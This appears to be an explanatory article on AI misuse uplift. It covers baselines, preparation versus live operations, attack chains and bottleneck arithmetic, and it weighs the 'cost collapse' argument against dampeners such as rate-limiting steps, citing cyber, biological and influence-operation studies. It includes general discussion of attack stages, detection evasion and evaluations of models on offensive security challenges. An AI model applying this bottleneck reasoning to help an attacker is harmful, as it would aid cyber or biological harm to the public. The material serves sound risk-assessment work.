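# Preparation and live operations in assessing AI misuse uplift

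## Uplift, preparation and bottlenecks

AI misuse uplift is how much more a malicious actor can achieve with access to an AI system than with other available resources. Governments, AI companies and outside researchers study it mostly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and influence operations (deceptive campaigns to sway an audience). According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

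AI can help an actor prepare for an operation, with research, planning, writing, coding or design. It can also help during the operation, inside a network, in a laboratory or in front of an audience. Much of the argument over AI misuse is about how preparation and live operations are connected. Some analysts expect easier preparation to lead more or less directly to more harm. Others think preparation rarely held attackers back, and that access, delivery, infrastructure and the risk of getting caught were greater obstacles. A newer view is that AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, are making the distinction obsolete.

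### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is a comparison, so an uplift figure means little unless its baseline is stated. Suppose a team needs ten days for a piece of research without help, five days with a search engine, and four days with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot and search engine together save six days compared with no help, but adding the chatbot to the search engine saves only one. The relevant baseline for misuse is whatever the actor would otherwise have used, which for nearly all actors of concern includes the internet.

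OpenAI used that kind of baseline in an early study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (an LLM is a large language model). The control group had the internet, and the other group had the internet plus GPT-4. For cyberattacks, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose comparing the time an AI takes to do a task with the time a person takes using non-AI tools. Both baselines made sense when capable models were new, but they make less sense as ordinary people use AI for more tasks, since the actor in question may already have an older model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly allows for three comparison groups: people without AI, people with an older tool, and people with a different AI system.

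The same guidelines warn that researchers use "baseline" both for a control group without AI and for a measurement of the same people before they got AI. The two are not interchangeable, because people may do better on a task the second time through practice alone, and a before-and-after comparison attributes that improvement to the AI. The cleaner design is a human uplift study that randomly assigns people to attempt the same tasks with or without AI access.

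Institutions disagree on what "uplift" covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares how they used the term in documents from 2024 and 2025. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Results reported as "uplift" may therefore measure different quantities.

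The word "uplift" also implies that AI helps. AI may make no difference, or may make people worse at the task, for instance if they follow a wrong answer it stated confidently. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" for this reason. "Uplift" is the established term in discussions of misuse, though, and it does no harm as long as readers remember that uplift can be zero or negative.

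Uplift also depends on the actor. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift becomes a clearer concept once researchers specify an actor's motives, skills and resources. A lone novice and a state laboratory can ask the same model the same question and get the same answer. That answer might keep the novice from giving up, while the laboratory already has staff who know it. Average uplift across the two would not accurately describe the effect on either.

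Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift that call for different evidence. Capability uplift means that AI lets an actor do something they could not do before, as when someone who has never managed to write a working program now can. Throughput uplift means that AI lets an actor do more of what they could already do, or do it faster, as when a fraud ring that used to write fifty personal letters a week now writes five thousand. The boundary between the two is blurry. The fraud ring could in principle always have written five thousand letters a week, but it never had the staff, so the added throughput may let it run a kind of campaign that it could not run before.

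### Preparation and live operation

Preparation, or offline work, is the research, planning, writing, coding and design an actor does before contact with the target. A live operation is work against the real target or in the real setting, where conditions change, errors have consequences and other people can detect the actor. In biology, the live part begins at the laboratory bench, well before there is any victim, because the actor is then working with real materials that may not behave as described.

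Mistakes in preparation are usually easy to correct. A programmer whose code fails can fix it and run it again without anyone else noticing. Mistakes in live operations can alert a defender, ruin scarce material or reveal who is responsible. Live operations also depend more on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions convey poorly. A model's explanation of a laboratory technique, even a perfect one, does not by itself give someone the manual skill to perform it.

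Operational security is an actor's ability to avoid detection, identification and interruption. Rodriguez and colleagues break it into evading discovery, evading attribution (being identified as responsible) and adapting when circumstances change. An actor can plan for some of this before the operation, but the rest depends on what the actor does during it.

The following examples are deliberately general, and the bottlenecks in them are possibilities, since the limiting stage varies from actor to actor.

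| | Cyberattack | Biology | Influence operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Researching a company and writing code | Reading the literature and planning laboratory work | Drafting posts and inventing personas |
| Live operation | Working inside the company's network | Doing the work at the bench | Publishing to real people and dealing with their replies |
| Possible bottleneck | Getting from a first foothold to anything valuable | Hands-on skill | Reaching anyone outside the operation's own accounts |
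| Operational security | Staying unnoticed by the security team | Obtaining materials and laboratory access without drawing attention | Keeping a platform from connecting the accounts |

### Attack chains and their bottlenecks

An attack chain is the ordered set of stages an actor must complete to cause harm. The best-known version comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the "kill chain" of American military targeting to computer intrusions. Their chain has seven stages:

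1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching targets.
2. Weaponization: building the malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, often through a flaw in the software.
5. Installation: the intruder gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: a channel opens between the foothold and the intruder.
7. Actions on objectives: theft, damage or whatever the intrusion was for.

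Reconnaissance and weaponization happen mostly before contact with the target, which leaves five stages of live work. But a single stage of preparation can take longer than all the live stages together.

It is a chain because an intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues apply this to the zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Finding one is a considerable achievement, but they argue that it is wasted if the intruder then reuses tools or infrastructure that the defenders already recognise and block. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still presents the seven steps as ones that adversaries must complete to reach their objective.

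Security teams who want more detail use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) says it is based on real-world observation. A tactic is a goal, such as gaining first access to a network, and a technique is a way of pursuing it. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, with new entries for techniques that involve AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATT&CK resembles the seven-stage chain but, as Microsoft points out, is not linear. It has a separate category for preparation, the *PRE Matrix*, which covers two tactics that take place outside the victim's environment, reconnaissance and resource development.

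In biology, OpenAI divided its GPT-4 study into the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Much of what these stages require cannot be provided in a text answer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for analysing the whole chain, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, rather than focusing narrowly on what models know about biology.

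At least two frameworks divide influence operations into stages. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes a chain of ten links, from acquiring assets (accounts, websites, even office space) to surviving a takedown. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, an open-source catalogue of manipulators' behaviour and possible responses, has phases that run from planning and preparation through execution to assessment. Institutions including the European Union and NATO have used it. Nimmo and Hutchins caution that their links are modular and that not every operator goes through all of them. This caution applies to any chain, and an analyst who treats an optional stage as compulsory will mistake it for an obstacle when the actor can skip it.

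The bottleneck is the stage that currently limits how often, how fast or how successfully an actor completes the whole chain. Bottleneck analysis means finding the limiting stages and asking whether AI relieves them. People measure bottlenecks differently. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a stage with significant hurdles for the attacker. In their cost estimates, they count any phase that takes at least 10% of the total resources, so one attack can have several bottlenecks.

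A stage's cost is a reasonable proxy for whether it is a bottleneck, but it can mislead. Suppose a criminal group spends most of its budget on programmers and can hire more whenever it likes, but relies on a single trusted associate to move the stolen money. Cheaper programming would leave more profit, but the group would still steal no more than the associate could move. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* comes closer to this sense of a bottleneck with its "rate-limiting step", which gets steeply harder as attackers do more of it.

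Evaluators distinguish tests of one skill from end-to-end tests, which require a model to complete a whole chain of stages. A model can pass the test for every skill and still fail to link the stages. It can also fail at one skill that a human partner would easily supply.

### Where the line blurs

Evading detection is the standard example of work that belongs to both preparation and live operations. An intruder can disguise a program weeks in advance, but only finds out whether the disguise holds when a real defender's software examines it. Nimmo and Hutchins say that disguising an account is essentially static, since the operator picks a persona and keeps it up, while evading detection is ongoing and often repetitive. They treat testing a platform's defences as a separate phase, and give the example of Russian military intelligence, which sent test phishing emails while preparing to target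 Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A test message is meant as preparation, but it can also leave a trace if it passes through a real company's filters.

MITRE has also moved towards finer categories in its catalogue, splitting the tactic of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). Staying hidden and weakening defences are different tasks, and an actor might prepare well for one and badly for the other. Neither tactic belongs wholly to preparation or to live operations.

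An operation can risk detection even while researching its targets. Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance, but Nimmo and Hutchins start theirs earlier, because someone who wants to look over targets on social media has probably already acquired an internet address, an email account and a profile, which a platform may be able to spot. An operation that survives a takedown often turns its last steps into the first steps of the next operation, and they concede that the point dividing the two is largely arbitrary.

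A harder case to classify is an intruder who is already inside a network, encounters an unfamiliar system, and stops to have a chatbot write a short program. The intruder could have done the same task in preparation, but now has limited time, cannot rehearse, and may set off an alarm if the answer is bad. This is live use of AI because the intruder is exposed to the target or its defenders at the time, which matters more than the date or the type of task. Logs of what people asked a model will not always show this exposure.

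### Three calculations

How much a piece of help matters depends on how the stages combine. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

The total time for an operation is the sum of its preparation and its live work. If an operation takes 60 days of preparation and 40 days of live work, and AI cuts the preparation by 90%, to 6 days, the total falls from 100 days to 46. The operation then goes a little more than twice as fast. Even if preparation took no time at all, the total would still be 40 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which they apply to speeding up one part of a program. The gain depends heavily on the starting split. With 10 days of preparation and 90 of live work, the same 90% cut takes the total from 100 days to 91.

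The calculation assumes that live work waits for preparation to finish, that the actor prepares afresh every time, and that better preparation doesn't shorten the live phase. The last assumption may understate the time AI saves. If better research also cut the live phase from 40 days to 30, the total would be 36 days. The assumption of fresh preparation overstates the saving. Golden Gate Institute lists infrastructure as a one-time set-up that supports many attacks, and an experienced group has already done that work. If 50 of the 60 preparation days are one-time work and only 10 recur, ten operations in a row take 550 days without AI and 415 with it. That is a saving of about 25%, compared with 54% for a beginner's first operation.

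If an operation needs all five of its steps to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance, the operation succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If AI makes any one step certain, the chance of success doubles to 6.25%. That increase could be judged large because the risk has doubled, or small because the operation still fails fifteen times out of sixteen.

The overall chance of success doubles because the step previously worked only 50% of the time. Perfecting a step that already worked 90% of the time raises the overall chance by only about 11%, whereas perfecting one that worked 5% of the time raises it twentyfold. If the actor cannot do some step at all, the overall chance is zero, however good the other steps become. In these terms, capability uplift means raising a step's chance of success from zero.

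This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the actor cannot skip or replace any of them, and that there is only one attempt. Independence is doubtful because good reconnaissance probably helps with several later steps at once. Raising the success rate of all five steps from 50% to 60% gives an overall chance of 7.8%, more than if one step were made certain. Repeated attempts matter more. At 3.1%, an actor needs 32 attempts on average for one success, so an actor who can easily make thousands is likely to succeed. However, defenders may learn from failed attempts, which lowers the odds of later ones. Hutchins and colleagues describe three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. The defenders stopped all three, learned from each, and by the third had protections at several stages of the chain.

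For actors who run operations continuously, the relevant measure is capacity, which is the smaller of the number of operations they can prepare and the number they can run live in a given period. If a group can prepare 20 operations a month and has the people and infrastructure to run 25 live, it completes 20. If AI then raises preparation tenfold, to 200 a month, output rises by only a quarter, to 25, because live work has become the bottleneck. Further help with preparation adds nothing. The same help would raise output tenfold, from 20 to 200, for a group that can run 500 live operations a month, perhaps because software does the delivering. A group that can run only 15 would see no increase because live work was already its bottleneck.

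This assumes that preparation and live work happen in parallel, that live capacity stays fixed, and that every operation is worth the same. But live capacity may soon grow, because a group with a backlog of prepared operations has a reason to recruit and could use the money it saves on preparation to do so. Operations also differ in value, and a group with 200 prepared and room for 25 can choose the most promising. Suppose each operation has the 3.1% chance of success from the five-step example. Before AI, 20 attempts a month yield 0.63 successes on average. With AI, 25 attempts yield 0.78. If choosing the best 25 also makes one of the five 50% steps certain to succeed, the average rises to 1.56, two and a half times the pre-AI figure, with no change in live capacity.

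## The case that cheaper preparation means more harm

In the last of those calculations, cheaper preparation greatly increased output only for groups with spare capacity for live operations. Analysts who expect cheaper preparation to cause more harm think many real attackers are in that position, or would be if they could complete the preparation at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, says that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of cyberattacks so far, and argues that AI is removing that constraint.

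### The cost collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most developed version of this view, which they call the "cost collapse" argument. Advanced attacks have traditionally required a lot of time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. Finding one zero-day vulnerability can take an expert months. These requirements have left complex attacks mostly to well-resourced actors. If AI automates the demanding stages, more actors can attempt such attacks.

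The argument applies even if a model has no superhuman skill and gives no help during the live operation. A model that only matches a competent exploit developer still gives a new capability to a small criminal group that could never hire one. Money saved on programming can also pay for servers or for people to run the intrusion. An exploit takes about as much work for a program with a thousand users as for one with a billion, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that cheaper exploits would open up targets that were once not worth the effort.

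### Measuring the fall in costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind propose a way to tell whether AI is bringing down the cost of attacks. Just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, the researchers would track the cost of a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks, and update it as attackers change their methods.

To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with Google's records of cyber incidents. They chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two common ways of attacking websites. Their criteria were frequency, severity and whether AI seemed likely to help. The last criterion is sensible for spotting trouble early, but it makes the basket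 a poor guide to cyberattacks in general, because it is likely to overstate how much AI helps with them.

The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks, using case records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to replicate the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

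| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

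The survey supports the cost collapse argument. Reconnaissance and weaponization, the two preparation phases, were the most common bottlenecks and together took about 55% of the cost. But if AI cut the cost of both phases by 90%, the average attack would still cost about half as much as before. The same budget would then pay for about twice as many attacks, which is a serious change, though "collapse" is a strong word for it. The total cost would fall by 90% only if AI made the live work much cheaper too.

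The figures are also uncertain, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. For six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert made an estimate, and a second commented on it. A single case can also dominate an average. Actions on objectives has by far the highest average dollar cost of any phase, at $525,000, but nearly all of that comes from SolarWinds, a 2020 state espionage campaign. Without it, the average is $16,500.

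The survey also has limits as a predictor of who will attack. The experts estimated the cost of attacks that had already happened, working from a detailed description of what the attacker did at each phase. An attacker starting from nothing also faces dead ends, abandoned attempts and the risk of arrest. And because the hypothetical attacker was a Google security expert, the survey measured what preparation costs a skilled person. It cannot show how far a novice is from being able to do the work at all, which is what matters for the claim that AI will enable a wider range of people to attack.

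For the third step, targeted testing, the researchers used 50 challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. The firm had kept the challenges private, which reduced the risk that they had appeared in a model's training data. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag", by solving a security problem. Some challenges tested a narrow skill, while others required the model to evade detection or pursue a broader objective across a simulated network.

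The final step combines the results into a "cost differential score" for each model. A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of attacks. The proposed inputs include how long the AI takes compared with a person using other tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The researchers tested one model and published its solve rates and a chart of where costs might fall.

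### An early result

That model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge counted towards only one skill, those percentages correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so one or two more successes could have changed the order of the lowest-scoring skills.

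The model often got the syntax of a command wrong, or fell back on a generic strategy and kept trying small variations of it. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better on operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. The 40% is still surprising to anyone who thinks staying hidden is the part of an attack that most needs human judgement. However, the model had only 30 commands per challenge, and evading detection over 30 commands is much easier than evading a security team for months.

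Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) found in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that AI at the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. That is throughput uplift, whereas the cost collapse argument also predicts that new actors will enter. They specified that models were unlikely to provide breakthroughs "in isolation". The tests ran the model without a human partner, and a person with some experience could have corrected many of the syntax errors that stopped it. The 22% solve rate is therefore weak evidence of how much cheaper an attack would be for someone using the model.

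AI has since become much better at the skill on which Gemini did worst. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Mozilla reported 271 Firefox bugs found by the model and rated 180 of them high severity. The cost of finding software flaws does seem to have collapsed. But the same paper warns against assuming that the price of a working attack will fall to the cost of running the model. An attacker has to combine vulnerabilities with other techniques and a means of delivery, and the combination has to work under operational constraints. Many candidate bugs will have no value to an attacker.

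### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from a large body of research that attackers can now use AI in several stages of an operation, not only to find flaws. As in the earlier five-step example, modest help at several steps can matter more than complete help at one. How much the help matters depends on who receives it.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, studied this in biology, with a mathematical model that applies to chains of steps in general. They wanted to know whether the greater danger comes from the large number of people with few resources or the small number of actors with many. In their model, an actor has to pass through N steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The model has three main assumptions:

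- Actors differ in "power", which follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.
- An actor's chance of passing a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for very weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for very strong ones.
- The steps are independent of each other.

If all N steps are equally hard and an actor of power *x* passes each with probability *p(x)*, the actor completes the chain with probability *p(x)* to the power of N. Multiplying that by the number of actors at the same level gives the expected number of successes. A long chain therefore reduces weak actors' chances much more than strong actors' chances, and the question is whether weak actors' greater numbers make up for it.

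As an invented example, suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. Each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 7.3 | 12% |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 55% |

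With five steps, the weak actors cause little of the harm, even though there are a hundred times as many of them, but with two steps they cause most of it. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their fuller model. The perpetrator of a biological event would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of necessary steps falls. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that defenders need to keep the steps difficult and hard to bypass.

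AI usually makes a step easier without removing it. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that easing several steps has much the same effect as removing steps, because it shortens the chain in practice. The earlier five-step example supports this. If AI raises the weak actors' chance of success from 10% to 50% on three of the steps, and the strong actors' from 90% to 95%, the weak actors' share of expected successes rises from 0.2% to 15%. That is slightly more than if two of the steps had been removed.

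Qureshi and colleagues apply this to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, and judge that it could make four of the seven steps in their version of the chain easier. They present this as a reply to Peppin and colleagues, who they say hold that a biological tool would have to change the chain by itself to add meaningfully to real-world risk. Under the chain model, Qureshi and colleagues are right that a tool does not need to do that much. But the size of the effect depends on how much easier each step becomes, and they offer only what they call a subjective judgement that the four steps could become easier.

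The S-shaped curve also affects who benefits. If AI help works like a modest increase in an actor's power, it makes little difference to someone at the bottom of the curve, whose chances stay close to zero, or to someone at the top, who would probably have passed the step anyway. People in the middle, such as someone with relevant training but no team, gain the most. Safety debates tend to focus on complete novices and may give too little attention to this middle group.

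Easier preparation could also increase the number of people who attempt an attack. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a six-parameter model that separates the number of actors with the resources and intent to carry out an attack from their technical and operational success rates. The separation is useful because a chatbot that makes an attack look feasible might lead more people to attempt one without making any of them better at it.

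### When the steps are linked

Assuming that steps are independent is less naive than it sounds, because the model already accounts for general ability by giving stronger actors a better chance at every step. But success at different steps can be linked in other ways that change the result. A weak actor with an independent 10% chance at each of five steps completes the chain once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose instead that one weak actor in ten has some talent that is enough for all five steps, and the other nine would fail at every one. The average chance at each step is still 10%, but one weak actor in ten now completes the chain. If AI then made three of the steps certain, nothing would change, because the talented actors would have passed them anyway and the rest would still fail at the other two. Links like this make weak actors more dangerous even without AI, and make AI help less important.

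The chance of success can also be linked to the harm that success would cause. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) points out that a more ambitious plan may be harder to carry out and may provoke a stronger public-health response. AI that encourages people to aim higher could therefore make them less likely to succeed.

The same paper more directly challenges the view that preparation is what matters. It rates actors' chances of success along a six-step biological chain as high for the early steps (intention, planning and biological data), low for making and testing a pathogen, and medium for releasing it. If those ratings are right, AI help with the early steps improves something that was already likely to work, and help with the later steps deserves more attention. The ratings are only notional, though, because the data to calculate these probabilities do not exist. The paper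 relies on expert judgement instead, as the DeepMind survey did.

### A step that stays impossible

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. If an actor cannot pass one step at all, gains on the other steps make no difference.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a step close to this extreme. He thinks establishing how a new organism would behave outside the laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than any earlier step. The difficulty is collecting real-world data, which he thinks neither biotechnology nor AI can speed up. He concludes that only highly resourced actors could develop such an agent. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors collectively pose the greater danger.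 But in their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson conclude nearly the opposite for a long chain, so their view is closer to his than he suggests.

His estimate of the difficulty is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it applies only to novel agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Someone planning a smaller attack might never face that step. Still, an obstacle like this would defeat the argument that cheaper preparation means more harm, because a weak actor with excellent plans would fail at the same point.

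Cyberattacks are different because criminals complete the whole chain every day. For many actors no step is impossible, so cheaper preparation can lead to more attacks as long as they have the capacity to carry them out. The cost collapse argument is therefore stronger for kinds of attack that are already common than for those that almost nobody has ever completed.

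## The case that harm is limited elsewhere

If a typical attack is profitable, something must be stopping criminals who can already complete one from launching more. People who doubt that easier preparation will greatly increase harm usually think the limit lies outside preparation, for instance in a shortage of good targets, the difficulty of moving stolen money or the fear of arrest. If they are right, AI could take over most of the research, writing and coding without changing the amount of harm much.

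Past experience gives this view some support. In *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson observes that patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s, even as phones replaced laptops and servers moved to the cloud. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* similarly notes that the cyber catastrophes people predicted around 2010 never came, and asks whether that uneasy balance will survive AI.

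### What holds the number of attacks down

The Golden Gate Institute's model of this puzzle starts with a hypothetical in which criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week. The institute asks why they don't carry out 2,000, and answers that at least one "dampener" must be limiting the number, either a rate-limiting step or a thermostatic effect.

A rate-limiting step is one whose returns fall steeply as attackers do more of it. Someone who sends scam emails to a company's staff will start with the employees who are easiest to identify and write to. AI that drafts emails faster only gets the sender to the harder targets sooner. In Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a security expert said that ransomware groups rush to use each cheap new exploit, run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks, and then go quiet until the next one appears.

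A thermostatic effect is a response to the volume of attacks that makes further attacks harder or less attractive. Victims train their staff, software companies fix flaws, police make arrests and governments retaliate. Attackers often hold back because they anticipate these responses. A zero-day exploit loses most of its value once a defender spots it, so its owner has a reason to use it sparingly. Golden Gate Institute for AI also mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital.

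An invented example shows how much these dampeners can matter. Suppose an attack costs $500, and attackers launch 1,000 a week because the thousandth brings in only $500. AI then halves the cost to $250. If each extra attack brings in 25 cents less than the one before, attackers continue until they reach 2,000 a week, double the original number. If each brings in $2.50 less, they stop at 1,100, an increase of 10%. Now suppose that, in the first case, a police crackdown takes $150 off the expected return from every attack. The number then settles at 1,400. The crackdown shrinks the increase but doesn't cancel it, and it costs public money, which a count of attacks leaves out.

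The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it meets three conditions:

1. It helps with every rate-limiting step.
2. No important thermostatic effect applies, for instance because attacks are still far below the level that would provoke retaliation.
3. It does not help defenders to the same degree.

Helping with every rate-limiting step is hard, which may be why models can become excellent at writing emails or code with little visible effect on crime. The institute likes Google DeepMind's approach of looking for bottlenecks, but notes that DeepMind's researchers left out "softer" work such as money laundering and did not consider how attackers and defenders react to each other.

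The conditions work better as a guide than as a strict test, because attacks could still increase somewhat if AI failed to meet one of them. The conditions also concern the number of attacks, and harm can rise while that number stays flat. Golden Gate Institute for AI notes that AI can help attackers by making attacks better targeted or harder to detect, without the extra activity that would provoke a response. The model comes from what the institute's *AI and Cybersecurity* calls an early, partial draft, and its ratings of each step are expert judgements.

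### Two ways to flood a website

The institute's clearest worked example is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a target with traffic from many hijacked machines. A network-level attack overwhelms the target's connection with a huge quantity of generic data. An application-level attack imitates real visitors, for example by filling in forms, to tie up databases and other resources. This second type is harder to detect and block, but the attacker has to adapt it to each target.

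| Step | Is it a bottleneck? | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up infrastructure | No | Nothing listed |
| Infecting machines | Depends | It could help find vulnerable machines, but the easy ones may run out |
| Controlling the machines | No | Nothing listed |
| Choosing targets | Only for attacks on many smaller organisations | Agents could collect details on large numbers of victims |
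| Adapting the attack to the target | Yes, for application-level attacks | Models could do this for many websites |
| Getting paid | Depends | AI could deal with victims who need help paying |

The Golden Gate Institute predicted that application-level attacks would increase, because AI could do the laborious work of adapting them. It expected network-level attacks to grow only marginally from AI, since AI would add little to the supply of easily infected machines or profitable, unprotected targets.

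Network-level attacks have grown far more than marginally, judging by a rough check against figures from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, the number of DDoS attacks more than doubled in 2025, and the largest network-level attacks grew by 700%. Cloudflare (2026) reports blocking 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. The number rose 519% from the first quarter to the second, which works out to an increase from about 130 attacks to about 805.

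In the third quarter, attacks of that size fell by almost 69%, according to *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026), a Dutch news report on Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare thinks the fall may be connected to law enforcement action against four large botnets (networks of hijacked devices). If so, it is a good example of a thermostatic effect, though a partial one, because a 69% fall leaves about 250 attacks, nearly twice as many as in the first quarter. Short attacks of less than one gigabit per second rose by 208% over the same period.

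These figures do not refute the institute's forecast, which was about the effect of AI, because they do not show that AI drove the growth. But they suggest that the supply of hijacked machines was a weaker limit than the institute thought. During the first half of 2026, Cloudflare saw attackers shift from botnets towards methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers. The forecast for application-level attacks is harder to check. Cloudflare (2026) counts network-level attacks individually (18.2 million in the third quarter) but measures application-level attacks in web requests (14.4 trillion), so its totals do not show which kind is more common.

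### What capability scores leave out

If the limits lie outside preparation, a model's score on a preparation task is weak evidence of harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that cyber evaluations generally have this problem. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating its frequency and consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, since criminals are more likely to use a tool that works. But adoption also depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them operate at greater scale, is easy to use and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

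Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested a common kind of misuse, asking a chatbot for help with small technical tasks during an attack. They put 100 realistic questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques, did not allow dramatic scaling and would not be enough for a complete novice to carry out an attack.

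That rating was a judgement about the models of the time. The assessment listed developments that would change it, including a much more accurate open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and freely available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that by November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting more AI-assisted attacks and blaming them largely on widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models". The method behind the moderate rating still makes sense, but the rating itself is probably out of date.

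Proponents' best evidence that harm is limited outside preparation comes from phishing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made fluent emails nearly free, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. The closure seems to have affected phishing more than ChatGPT did.

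Another possible explanation, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, is that criminals have been slow to adopt AI. A count of attacks would also not show whether each email fooled more people. And some scammers may not want better emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

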